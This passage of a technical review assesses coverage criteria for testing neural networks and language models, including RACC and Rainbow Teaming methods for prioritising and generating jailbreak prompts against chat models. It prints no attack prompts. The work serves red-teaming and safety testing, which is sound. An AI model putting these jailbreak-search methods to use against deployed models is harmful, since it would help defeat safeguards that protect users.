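Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised neuron coverage and measured the effect on failures. They added a term to two standard methods for making adversarial examples. The term rewards activity spread evenly over a layer, so that more units exceed the threshold for coverage. They varied the term's weight to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for six classifiers and two steering networks. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success rate,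 one for each combination of network, method and threshold. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. The average success rate was 65% without the term and 35% at its highest weight.

The requirement of 0.7 is strict. A correlation of 0.5 could still be quite useful to a tester, and one 56-layer classifier had five correlations of about that size. The inconsistency is a bigger problem. At the same threshold, one digit classifier had a correlation of 0.76 with the first method and −0.16 with the second, so a tester could not have known in advance whether raising coverage would help. The fall in the success rate is weaker evidence, because a search with two goals usually makes less progress on each.

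Raising coverage made the test sets worse in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit, altered them so that coverage rose by about 40%, and found that the network classified 45% of them as an 8. Images of 8 activate more units than those of other digits, so pushing images towards 8 was an easy way to raise coverage. They also examined images that DeepXplore and a similar tool had generated from driving scenes. Many were completely white but kept the original scene's steering label, so the "failures" they exposed were meaningless.

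Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested whether raising coverage improves a network in the way that fixing bugs improves a program. They generated adversarial examples, added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training data, and trained the network again. After ten rounds, they compared twelve coverage measures with eleven measures of the networks' robustness to attack. All 132 correlations lay between −0.4 and 0.4. Coverage guidance did find adversarial examples, but it made larger and more visible changes to the inputs than gradient-based methods did. Effective adversarial examples also did not necessarily raise coverage.

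Yang and colleagues repeated this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether seven coverage criteria correlated with the number of faults, across 210 combinations of criterion, network and test-set size. Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion showed them consistently.

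### Ranking tests by coverage or by uncertainty

Labelling test data is expensive, so testers would like to label the likeliest failures first. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score for this that ignores the network's internals. It uses only the probabilities p₁ to p_N that a classifier gives to its N classes:

ξ = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The score is highest when the classifier is most uncertain. Class probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a score of 0.34, while 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.64, so a person would label the second input first.

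Feng and colleagues compared rankings by how early the failures appeared, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, with a random order scoring about 0.5. On 10,000 digit images and the classifier LeNet-5, ranking by uncertainty scored 0.984, while ranking by the coverage criteria scored between 0.023 and 0.658. Uncertainty took less than half a second to compute, and k-multisection coverage took more than nine hours.

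The main problem with coverage was that a few images were enough to reach its maximum. At a threshold of 0, a single image activated every unit. At 0.75, the first 22 images reached the maximum for the whole set, leaving no new units by which to rank the other 9,978. Top-k coverage had the lowest score, 0.023, but this is probably an accident. Every image has the same top-k coverage on its own, so most of that ranking depended on how the program ordered ties.

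Activations can nevertheless help to identify failures. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, altered each image harmlessly, for example by rotating or blurring it, and added up how much the activations changed:

score(x) = Σᵢ |Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x′)|

Here Nᵢ(x) is the output of unit i on the original image and Nᵢ(x′) is its output on the altered one. To save time, they summed only over the units that reacted most. When they selected the top 5% of images for one digit classifier, 81.8% were failures, which was 20% better than the other methods they tested, including neuron coverage and DeepGini. Their score measures how unstable the network's processing of an image is, whereas coverage measures how far the image differs from earlier tests. Instability seems to be the better guide to failure, at least for small classifiers.

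### Objections to the layer-wise criterion

NLC, the criterion based on how the units of a layer vary together, outperformed older criteria in its developers' evaluation. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute both the criterion and the evaluation in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

Adding a test can lower the NLC score, so NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that does. The score then depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a unit outputs +10 and −10 on two tests and +5 and −5 on two others. If the tests with larger outputs come first, the variance stays at 100 because the fuzzer ignores the other two. If the tests with smaller outputs come first, the variance starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet photographs 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. They also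 found that the last layer accounted for over 89% of the score in every network they tested, although NLC is supposed to reflect all the layers.

The dispute over the evaluation matters more for red teaming. The developers of NLC first ranked test sets by how good they believed them to be, then counted it in a criterion's favor if its scores followed that ranking. One set contained 1,000 images that were altered like adversarial examples but that the network still classified correctly. They assumed this set was worse than 10,000 ordinary images, and only NLC gave it a lower score.

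Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that such images are good tests because they lie close to the point where the network changes its answer. To check, they made 101 faulty copies of a network and counted how many each kind of test set exposed. Ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46. The difference is far too small to show that altered images are better, but it does show that the developers could not assume they were worse.

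They also object more generally that a test set of only rare cases may expose many failures but have low coverage because it leaves ordinary behaviour untested, while a set of ordinary cases may have high coverage and expose no failures. They therefore think researchers should compare criteria on real or deliberately inserted faults, or by how well the criteria guide a test generator.

### Separating errors from alterations

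Adversarial examples differ from ordinary inputs because someone has altered them and because the network gets them wrong. If they raise coverage, either difference could be the reason. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) designed a control to separate the two explanations.

They tested seven criteria: neuron, k-multisection, boundary, strong-activation and causality-aware coverage, NLC, and the NLC variant that ignores tests that would lower the score. The six language models they used cover the three main transformer designs. Encoder models such as BERT are mostly used to classify text. Decoder models such as LLaMA generate text token by token, as chatbots do. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 turn one text into another, as in translation. All six models date from 2018 to 2023 and have at most 7 billion weights, so even this recent study provides little direct evidence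 about current models.

For the classification tasks, the control worked as follows.

1. Take 5,000 texts that the model classifies correctly, and measure their coverage.
2. Alter characters or words in each text until the model gets it wrong. Add these 5,000 failures to the originals and measure coverage again.
3. Alter the original texts in a similar way, but keep only versions that the model still classifies correctly. Add 5,000 of these to the originals instead, and measure coverage a third time.
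4. Compare the two increases. Any difference between them should come from the errors.

On the classification tasks, harmless alterations to the texts raised LLaMA's boundary coverage by almost the same amount as alterations that caused failures. The failures raised it from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on how the researchers had altered the texts. Without step 3, that increase would make the criteria look effective. The table gives the increases in percentage points, first for texts that the model still got right and then for texts that it got wrong.

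| Criterion | Decoder: right / wrong | Encoder: right / wrong | Encoder-decoder: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

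For decoder models, harmless alterations produced about 98% of the increase in boundary coverage that failures did. For encoder-decoder models they produced more.

The paper's abstract gives the average difference as 0.32%, but its results section gives both 0.32% and 0.28%. The figure to use is 0.23 percentage points, the average of all 33 comparisons in the results table, which also include lower thresholds and NLC.

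The difference is small, but when Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons they could test. None of those 16 involved NLC or its variant. The clearest exception is neuron coverage in decoder models, where failures added more than twice as much coverage as harmless alterations. Even there, the gap is only 2.2 percentage points across 5,000 texts, so any single text would give a fuzzer very little information. Some of the gap may also come from the alterations themselves. The researchers describe the two kinds as similar, but the failing texts may have had a different number of edits.

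### Letting coverage guide the search

A weak signal can still be useful in a fuzzer, because the search applies it thousands of times. Ren and colleagues tested this with 1,000 starting texts and simple mutations, such as replacing a word with a synonym or changing the tense. Each search generated 10,000 new texts. The guided searches added a mutated text to the starting texts if it raised coverage.

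| Search | Misclassified texts out of 10,000 | Time reported for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 | None |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three criteria | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

These counts support the abstract's figure of 4.56 percentage points for the best search, not the 3.35 given in the introduction. The best search found 29% more failures than random mutation, which is a worthwhile gain. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

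On translation and summarisation, the researchers measured how much the altered inputs reduced BLEU, a score for the overlap between a model's text and a reference text. Random mutation lowered it by 7.11%, guidance by a single criterion by 7.56% to 7.94%, and guidance by all three criteria by 10.65%. Guidance was much slower here, and the search using all three criteria took over two hours.

Coverage may not explain all of these gains. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the random search mutated only the original texts, while the guided searches also mutated texts they had already changed. Repeated edits take a text further from its original, which makes an error more likely and can also change the meaning, in which case the model's new answer may be right. The combined search could accumulate more edits because it kept a text if any of the three criteria rose. A fairer baseline would keep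 the same number of mutated texts but choose them at random.

The comparison also gives every search the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. At its observed rate of success, random mutation would need about 2,870 more texts to match the combined search. Guidance therefore saves time only if generating and running those texts takes longer than the 265 seconds that guidance adds.

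### Why new activations need not mean failure

Coverage criteria compare an input's activations with those of earlier inputs. None of their formulas include the correct answer, which is needed to tell whether the model failed on that input.

Suppose a network classifies a picture as a face if unit 1 has a higher output than unit 2, and as a car otherwise. For one photograph of a face, the outputs are 0.62 and 0.61. A slight alteration changes them to 0.61 and 0.62, so the network classifies the face as a car. Both outputs stay above a threshold of 0.5 and within the same fifth of the range from 0 to 1, and the activations move a Euclidean distance of only 0.014. Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage with k = 5 and any reasonable distance rule would all miss this failure.

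Brightening a second photograph of a face changes the outputs from 0.62 and 0.10 to 0.95 and 0.10. This reaches a new section of unit 1's range and moves the activations more than twenty times as far, but the answer is still correct.

High coverage and failure sometimes occur together because they can have a common cause. Altering an input tends to move it away from the network's training data, which produces unusual activations and also makes mistakes more likely. This would explain why the correlations are often weak rather than absent, and why they change sign between networks. It also fits the small gains from guided fuzzing.

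Yan and colleagues add that a network's behaviour may depend on the whole pattern of activations rather than on which units pass a threshold. *RACC* is one attempt to count something more meaningful than units.

The same problem affects the most favourable evidence on jailbreaks. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), which tested models that are now out of date, found that jailbreaks and ordinary queries differed clearly in coverage. It proposed using the difference to detect jailbreaks, decide which prompts to test first and generate new attacks. But jailbreaks often contain long or strangely worded text, and that alone could change coverage. A control like the one in *Antidote or Placebo?* would compare successful jailbreaks with equally strange prompts that the model still refuses. Without this control, a detector may only be recognising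 odd wording. Such a detector could still help screen incoming prompts, but it would not help much in a search where nearly all the candidates are oddly worded.

### The case for coverage as a measure of variety

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that variety is valuable in itself. A red team learns little from repeatedly finding the same jailbreak in different words, and a criterion that favours different inputs could prevent this. Pei and colleagues had already observed that inputs of different classes activate different neurons.

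Ren and colleagues found good support for this in language models. They compared real texts with slightly altered copies of a small sample, a design that NLC's developers had used on film reviews. They expected the real texts to score highest, even against a larger set of copies. For LLaMA on classification tasks, boundary coverage was 45% for the real texts, 36% for the larger set of copies and 26% for a set of copies the same size as the real set.

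The paper's tables show the expected order in 43 of 55 cases, although the paper reports 44 of 56. Most of the exceptions came from NLC and its variant, which produced the expected order in only 3 of 10 cases. Another test compared three sets of texts. The researchers expected a set drawn from two categories to score highest, a set of the same size from one category to score lower, and a set half that size from that same category to score lowest. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 cases.

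The other common proposal is to combine criteria. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found that criteria based on units complement those that measure distance from the training data, such as surprise coverage. The best fuzzing result in *Antidote or Placebo?* also came from a combination. But Yan and colleagues found that most criteria correlate with one another, some strongly, so adding more may provide little new information.

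Variety in test inputs is a smaller benefit than finding failures, and testers may be able to get it without using the model's internals. For example, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* measures how varied a set of images is without looking inside the network. A fair trial of coverage for red teaming would therefore compare it with a measure of variety computed from the prompts alone. Variety may also have little bearing on other properties that testers care about. Guo and colleagues describe a study that found only weak correlations between coverage and a model's fairness.

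### The same dispute in software testing

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether higher code coverage makes tests more effective. Two of the critical studies of neuron coverage, presented at the same conference in November 2020, take opposite sides. Yan and colleagues call the correlation between higher code coverage and better software well established, and cite ten studies. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work by Inozemtseva and colleagues that found no correlation between code coverage and defect detection. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues say there is still no conclusive evidence that a stricter coverage criterion detects more faults than a weaker one.

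Test set size is part of the difficulty. A larger set usually covers more code and finds more bugs, so the two can rise together even if coverage itself doesn't help find bugs. Studies of neural networks face the same problem. Ren and colleagues added equal numbers of failing and harmless texts, which controlled for size as well as for alteration.

Developers can use a code coverage report to find code that no test has executed, where their tests cannot have found a bug. Neuron coverage can't be used this way because a network computes nearly all its units on every input, so low neuron coverage does not show that a red team has missed anything. The case for neuron coverage therefore has to rest on measured correlations with failure, which are much weaker than one would expect from the analogy with code.

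## Coverage defined over concepts instead of units

Unit-level criteria count everything a language model computes for a prompt, but most of that computation concerns grammar, topic and wording, and has little to do with whether the model will refuse. A newer proposal is to measure coverage only along directions in activation space that represent concepts relevant to the test, such as violence or deception. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so a concept can involve thousands of units and still count as one item.

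### Directions from a set of harmful prompts

*RACC* (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) derives its directions from a calibration set, a small collection of harmful prompts that represents the categories under test.

1. Take 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from the categories of a safety benchmark.
2. Run the model on each prompt x and record the activation vector h(x) at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the average vector μ₀ and compute the first 64 principal components, v₁ to v₆₄. The first is the direction along which the calibration prompts differ most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it.
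4. For any new prompt, compute its projection on each component: f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ₀).

This reduces a prompt from several thousand numbers per layer to 64. The researchers also sort the projected calibration prompts into 32 clusters, each with a centre. They repeat the procedure for four layers and average the coverage scores.

A small example has three directions and two clusters, centred at (5, 5, 0) and (−5, 0, 5). Prompt A has the projections (7, 3, −1) and prompt B has (4, 7, 1). The first three criteria in the table apply to single concepts, and the other three apply to combinations of concepts.

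| Criterion | Items to cover | A test covers an item if | Coverage by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | Directions | its projection exceeds a threshold ε | 2/3 with ε = 5 |
| Top-k feature | Directions | the direction is among its k strongest | 2/3 with k = 1 |
| Feature intensity | Equal sections of each direction's range | its projection falls in the section | 5/15 with five sections from −10 to 10 |
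| Semantic cluster | Clusters | it is closer to this centre than to any other | 1/2 |
| Pairwise concept | Pairs of directions | both projections exceed ε | 1/3 with ε = 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary | Clusters | this centre is the nearest but more than δ away | 0/2 with δ = 8 |

All the calibration prompts are harmful, so the components describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, and a harmless prompt doesn't necessarily score zero. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. As printed, the formulas for safety feature and pairwise coverage count only positive projections, so flipping a component's sign could change the score.

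### Paraphrases, harmless prompts and jailbreaks

RACC's coverage criteria are meant to rise when a test set gains jailbreaks that work, but not when it gains paraphrases or harmless prompts. Each test started with a plain set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of one kind, with further harmful prompts from the same benchmark as the baseline. The benchmarks were SorryBench (over 400 prompts in 44 categories) and ORBench-Toxic (thousands in 10 categories). The three models tested, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, have about 7 billion weights each and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are not evidence about current systems.

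The table shows the percentage increase in coverage over the plain set, averaged across the models and across either the six RACC criteria or the five unit-level criteria.

| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: units | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Paraphrases | 1.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| Harmless instructions | 0.8 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
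| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

Harmless prompts inflate RACC less than they inflate unit-level coverage. Unit-level coverage rose more for harmless instructions than for anything else, mainly because of the top-k criteria and TensorFuzz's distance rule. Neuron coverage hardly moved, since the plain sets already activated about 99% or more of the units. Replacing part of the plain set with harmless prompts, while keeping its size constant, lowered RACC's average by 5% on SorryBench and 10% on ORBench, but raised the unit-level average by 17% and 30%.

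The benchmark's labels can still make the coverage score misleading. In a case study on ORBench, the prompt with the highest pairwise coverage score asked how the assistant protects user data from hackers, a question that a model should answer.

RACC only partly ignores paraphrases. On ORBench they added about three fifths as much coverage as new harmful prompts did.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than the averages suggest. For Vicuna on SorryBench, jailbreaks raised RACC's average by 7.63% and ordinary harmful prompts by 7.62%. *RACC* also reports experiments on Vicuna that vary one setting of each criterion at a time. Jailbreaks added less coverage than ordinary harmful prompts in 29 of these 36 comparisons and more in only four, although the paper's text reports the opposite for the single-concept criteria. But in another table, for the same model and benchmark at the default settings,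 jailbreaks added 10.2% and ordinary harmful prompts 5.8%. These differences probably depend on which prompts the researchers happened to sample.

Another experiment better supports RACC as a measure of variety. The researchers built sets of 100 prompts from two, five or ten harm categories. Compared with the two-category sets, RACC's average was 21% higher with five categories and 52% higher with ten. The unit-level average barely changed, falling by 4% with five categories and rising by 1% with ten.

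### Ordering tests and choosing prompts

A tester who can't run every prompt can use coverage to decide which to run first. The researchers tried this on pools in which half the prompts were invalid, either paraphrases or harmless instructions. They grouped the prompts into batches and ranked the batches by how much coverage each would add. On SorryBench, 75% of the prompts in the first half of the ranking were valid with the single-concept criteria, and 25% with the unit-level criteria. On ORBench, the best RACC ranking reached 67% and the unit-level one 38%. A random order would give about 50%, so the unit-level criteria did worse than random because they moved the harmless instructions to the front.

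The other trial is closer to red teaming. Its pool consisted of jailbreak attempts, 70% of which had failed. Halfway through the ranking, RACC had selected an average of 110 to 115 successful attempts, depending on the criteria, compared with 89 for the unit-level ranking. Because the failed attempts were jailbreaks too, odd wording alone is less likely to explain this result than it is to explain the coverage increases above.

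RACC's selections also covered 37 or 38 of the 44 harm categories by that point, compared with 33 for the unit-level ranking. This advantage is less impressive because each batch came from a single category, so a tester could have spread the selection over the categories by reading the labels, without running the model.

### Coverage of learned features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find directions without first listing kinds of harm. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, its dictionary. In a common version, it computes feature activations z = ReLU(hW), rebuilds the vector as ĥ = zWᵀ, and trains to minimise

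‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Another language model can then describe each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use these features to measure and extend training data. Their measure, feature activation coverage, compares a dataset with an anchor corpus, a large collection of text relevant to the task:

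FAC = (relevant features that the dataset activates) / (relevant features that the anchor corpus activates)

Li and colleagues use a language model to select the relevant features. If the anchor corpus activates 200 of them and the dataset activates 150 of those, coverage is 75% and 50 features are missing. For each missing feature, they have a language model write texts that fit its description. They choose one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, show both to the model as examples, and ask for more. They keep only new texts that pass an activation threshold. This is similar to how a fuzzer targets a branch that no test has reached.

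Training on this synthetic data raised a model's score for detecting toxic text (the area under the precision-recall curve) from 39% to 63%, compared with 50% for the full human-labelled dataset. Across datasets, coverage and score had a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers fixed the total at 200 texts, the score still rose as those texts covered more of the missing features, so quantity does not explain the whole effect.

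Feature activation coverage measures the diversity of training data. Li and colleagues judged it by how much a model learned from the data and did not search a finished model for inputs that make it misbehave. A feature that is useful to add to training data may be unrelated to such a model's failures.

Features are more practical than units because an uncovered feature comes with a description. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and found 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, that were missing from the whole suite. These included questions of regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining its own limitations. Keeping professional boundaries in role-play did appear, but it was among the least covered concepts. A developer can write tests for these concepts,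 as for the gaps in a code coverage report.

The raw percentage is harder to use. A language model judged that between 5% and 35% of the Llama features were relevant to any one of these benchmarks, so full coverage would be a pointless target. Some features may also be impossible to cover in practice. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured how many features activate at least once as the number of prompts grows. In the first layer, several dictionaries passed 99% within roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, which is consistent with some features activating very rarely or never.

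Feature coverage can also identify redundant tests. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) tracks how quickly a growing sample of a benchmark's questions activates the features that the full benchmark does. If coverage levels off early, the remaining questions add few new features. A redundancy score based on this curve had a rank correlation of 0.85, over 17 benchmarks, with how well small samples reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of models. The features also show overlap between benchmarks. A set of competition mathematics problems activated 63% of the features that a set of school problems did, but the school problems activated only 10% of the competition set's features. A red team could compare prompt collections in the same way before generating any responses, though the study did not test whether a collection with redundant prompts removed would still find the same failures.

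### Failures with no direction to cover

Full coverage means only that the tests reached every item on a list determined by the calibration set or the dictionary. In one of RACC's own experiments, for example, the researchers calibrated it on two of ORBench's ten categories, then measured coverage for sets of 100 prompts from the same two categories, from one of them and one other, or from two others. Average coverage was 10% lower when the prompts shared only one category with the calibration set and 25% lower when they shared none.

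The paper presents this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. I agree, but it also reveals a risk for red teams. Prompts about kinds of harm missing from the calibration set score lower than additional prompts about kinds it includes, so a search guided by the score would tend to neglect the missing kinds. The loss was moderate here, but the excluded categories were standard benchmark harms, which have much in common. A failure that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark could overlap much less with the calibration set.

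Two prompts with the same 64 projections count as identical under all six criteria, even if they differ greatly in the thousands of other dimensions. Cluster boundary coverage also measures distance only within the 64 directions. A tester could record how much of each activation vector lies outside them, but this remainder might be large for any unusual text, which would bring back the main weakness of novelty criteria.

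Sparse autoencoders learn from much broader text, so their dictionaries are less tied to a list of known harms. Bohacek and colleagues point out, however, that their method cannot detect a concept the model does not represent, and that an active feature does not show that the model can handle the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and describes two further problems. Splitting divides one concept among several features, which inflates the number of things to cover. Absorption lets a specialised feature take over part of a general one, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent. For example, a weapons feature might stay inactive on a prompt about crossbows because a crossbow feature has replaced it.

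The features also become less reliable on unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, such as that no feature is active only when some other feature is. Real dictionaries meet these conditions on their training data, but increasingly fail to as the test data become less similar to it. Jailbreaks are often unlike ordinary text, so features may be least reliable on the prompts that matter most to a red team.

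In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, for 113 tasks. Average performance fell slightly when practitioners could also choose probes based on sparse autoencoder features. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, the feature-based probes often generalised worse than a simple classifier trained on the raw activations.

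Good scores for a dictionary also do not show that its features are the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. One version, whose directions could move only slightly, matched and sometimes beat the fully trained autoencoders at preserving the model's predictions.

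Simpler directions may even cover more concepts than autoencoder features do. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted how many of 159 reference classes had at least one matching feature in a model of satellite data. Principal components matched 153, the raw values 151, and the autoencoders between 111 and 146. This only slightly supports RACC's use of principal components, because each autoencoder was trained only once and satellite data is very different from language.

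### Counting kinds of behaviour

Testers can also define coverage by what a prompt asks for and how the model responds, which requires no access to internals. Much of this work follows *Rainbow Teaming*, a 2024 system whose measurements are now out of date. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming's archive as a grid, with risk categories such as cybercrime on one axis and styles of attack on the other. At each step the system takes a stored prompt, chooses a cell, and has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. It then runs the target model on the new prompt, and a judge decides whether that prompt should replace the one in the cell. Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it keeps the best example of each kind instead of the best overall.

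*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses the same two dimensions. *T-MAP* (2026) applies an eight-by-eight grid to agents (models that act through software tools), where the risks include lost property and leaked data. The grid has 64 cells, far fewer than the entries in a feature dictionary, so a person can read them all.

If testers count a cell as covered only when the judge finds a prohibited response, grid coverage directly counts the kinds of failure found. RACC and feature coverage don't record whether the model failed. Grid coverage still depends on the judge, but not on any link between unusual activations and failures.

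A grid can omit a kind of failure just as a calibration set can. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) lists among its limitations that its categories are fixed in advance and that the size of the grid limits how many prompts it can hold. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a fixed grid. This allows unplanned groups to appear, although differently worded prompts may still exploit the same weakness. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) keeps a labelled archive so that defenders can sort its findings by strategy, but this makes the search space smaller.

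RACC's calibration set comes from a benchmark's list of categories, so RACC starts from much the same knowledge as a grid. Its developers compared it only with unit-level criteria, so the comparison doesn't show whether the projections add anything to category labels or to a measure of text similarity. The best evidence that internals do add something comes from Li and colleagues, who found that text-based measures of diversity correlated only weakly with improvements from training data. They did not test whether the same holds for finding failures.

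Research on code written by language models tests more directly whether coverage helps find faults. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) count how many requirements in a programming prompt a set of tests exercises. They ask a language model whether a test follows from the prompt, then increase the model's attention to one requirement at a time. If this raises the model's confidence enough, the test counts as covering that requirement. Tests generated to raise this coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults on two benchmarks, while tests generated to raise code coverage found 18% and 24%.

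That method takes its requirements from the specification and uses the internals only to connect tests to them. A red team could similarly track which rules in a developer's written policy its prompts have tested. Such rules are much less precise than the description of a small function, so deciding which prompt tests which rule would be harder.

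## Solving for an input that causes a failure

Coverage helps a tester choose among inputs that already exist. SAGE and KLEE also calculate new inputs by solving the conditions under which a program takes a chosen path. The same method works on a small ReLU network, where the tester can add the failure itself as a condition. It is much harder to use on a language model, partly because of the model's size.

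### One linear program for each activation pattern

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

Suppose an output below 0 is a failure. The seed (0.6, 0.2) gives h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0, so its activation pattern is (on, off), and its output is y = 0.9. Every input with this pattern has y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. Unit 1 is on only if x₁ > x₂, so y is above 0.5 for all of these inputs and none of them causes a failure.

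The tester now flips one condition, as DART does with the last branch of a run. If unit 2 is on as well, then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the output becomes

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5 = 1.5 − 2x₂.

A failure with this pattern requires x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ > 0.75. The input (0.9, 0.8) meets all three conditions. Running the network on it gives h₁ = 0.1, h₂ = 0.7 and y = −0.1, which confirms the failure.

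| Pattern (h₁, h₂) | Inputs with this pattern | Output y | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | Nowhere |
| on, on | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1.5 − 2x₂ | x₂ > 0.75 |
| off, off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.5 | Nowhere |
| off, on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 |

Finding the lowest y within one pattern is a linear program, a search for the lowest or highest value of a linear expression under linear conditions. Standard solvers can handle them with many thousands of variables. But there can be too many programs to solve, because 30 units can have about a billion patterns and 300 units can have 2 × 10⁹⁰.

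Many patterns may be empty. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer divides the square along a straight line, and 30 lines create at most 466 regions. But an image or a prompt has hundreds or thousands of input values, and with that many, this limit rules out very few patterns.

### DeepCheck: failures within the seed's pattern

Two systems from 2018 avoided listing all the patterns by starting from a real input. Both tested small image classifiers, so their results are now of historical interest.

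Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) presented DeepCheck in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*. It looks for inputs that cause a failure and produce the same activation pattern as the seed.

1. Translate the network into an ordinary program in which each ReLU is an if-statement.
2. Run the program on a seed image and record which branch each unit takes. Along this path every unit's value is a linear function of the pixels, so the program can also keep track of each pixel's coefficient.
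3. Rank the pixels by importance. The most useful ranking multiplied each pixel's value by its coefficient in the output for the predicted digit.
4. Treat one or two pixels as unknowns and leave the others as they are.
5. Collect the inequalities that keep every unit in its recorded state. Add the requirements that a different digit has the highest output and that the unknown pixels stay within their valid range.
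6. Pass the formula to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver.

Gopinath and colleagues tested a network that classified handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. It had 784 input pixels followed by four layers of ten units. They used ten training images, one of each digit, and in every image they found at least one pixel that could change the prediction by itself. In total, 126 of the 7,840 pixels could do this.

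With the ranking, DeepCheck tried an average of 8 pixels before its first success and never more than 21. Scanning each image from the top left took 286 tries on average, but that is a poor baseline because the corners of these images are blank. A random order would still have taken about 197 tries, given how many vulnerable pixels each image had.

They tested pairs drawn only from the 39 highest-ranked pixels of each image, which gives 741 pairs per image. In every image, some pairs changed the prediction even though neither pixel could do so alone. The number of such pairs ranged from 10 for one digit to 186 for another.

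A solver is hardly necessary when only one pixel is unknown. Trying all 256 brightness levels for each of the 784 pixels in turn takes about 200,000 runs of a tiny network, and would also find failures with a different activation pattern, which DeepCheck can't find. In the worked example, DeepCheck would start from (0.6, 0.2) and report no failure. Solving has a clearer advantage when many inputs are unknown and trying every combination is impossible, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that a path condition with even one unknown could strain the solvers of the time.

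### DeepConcolic: switching on one unit at a time

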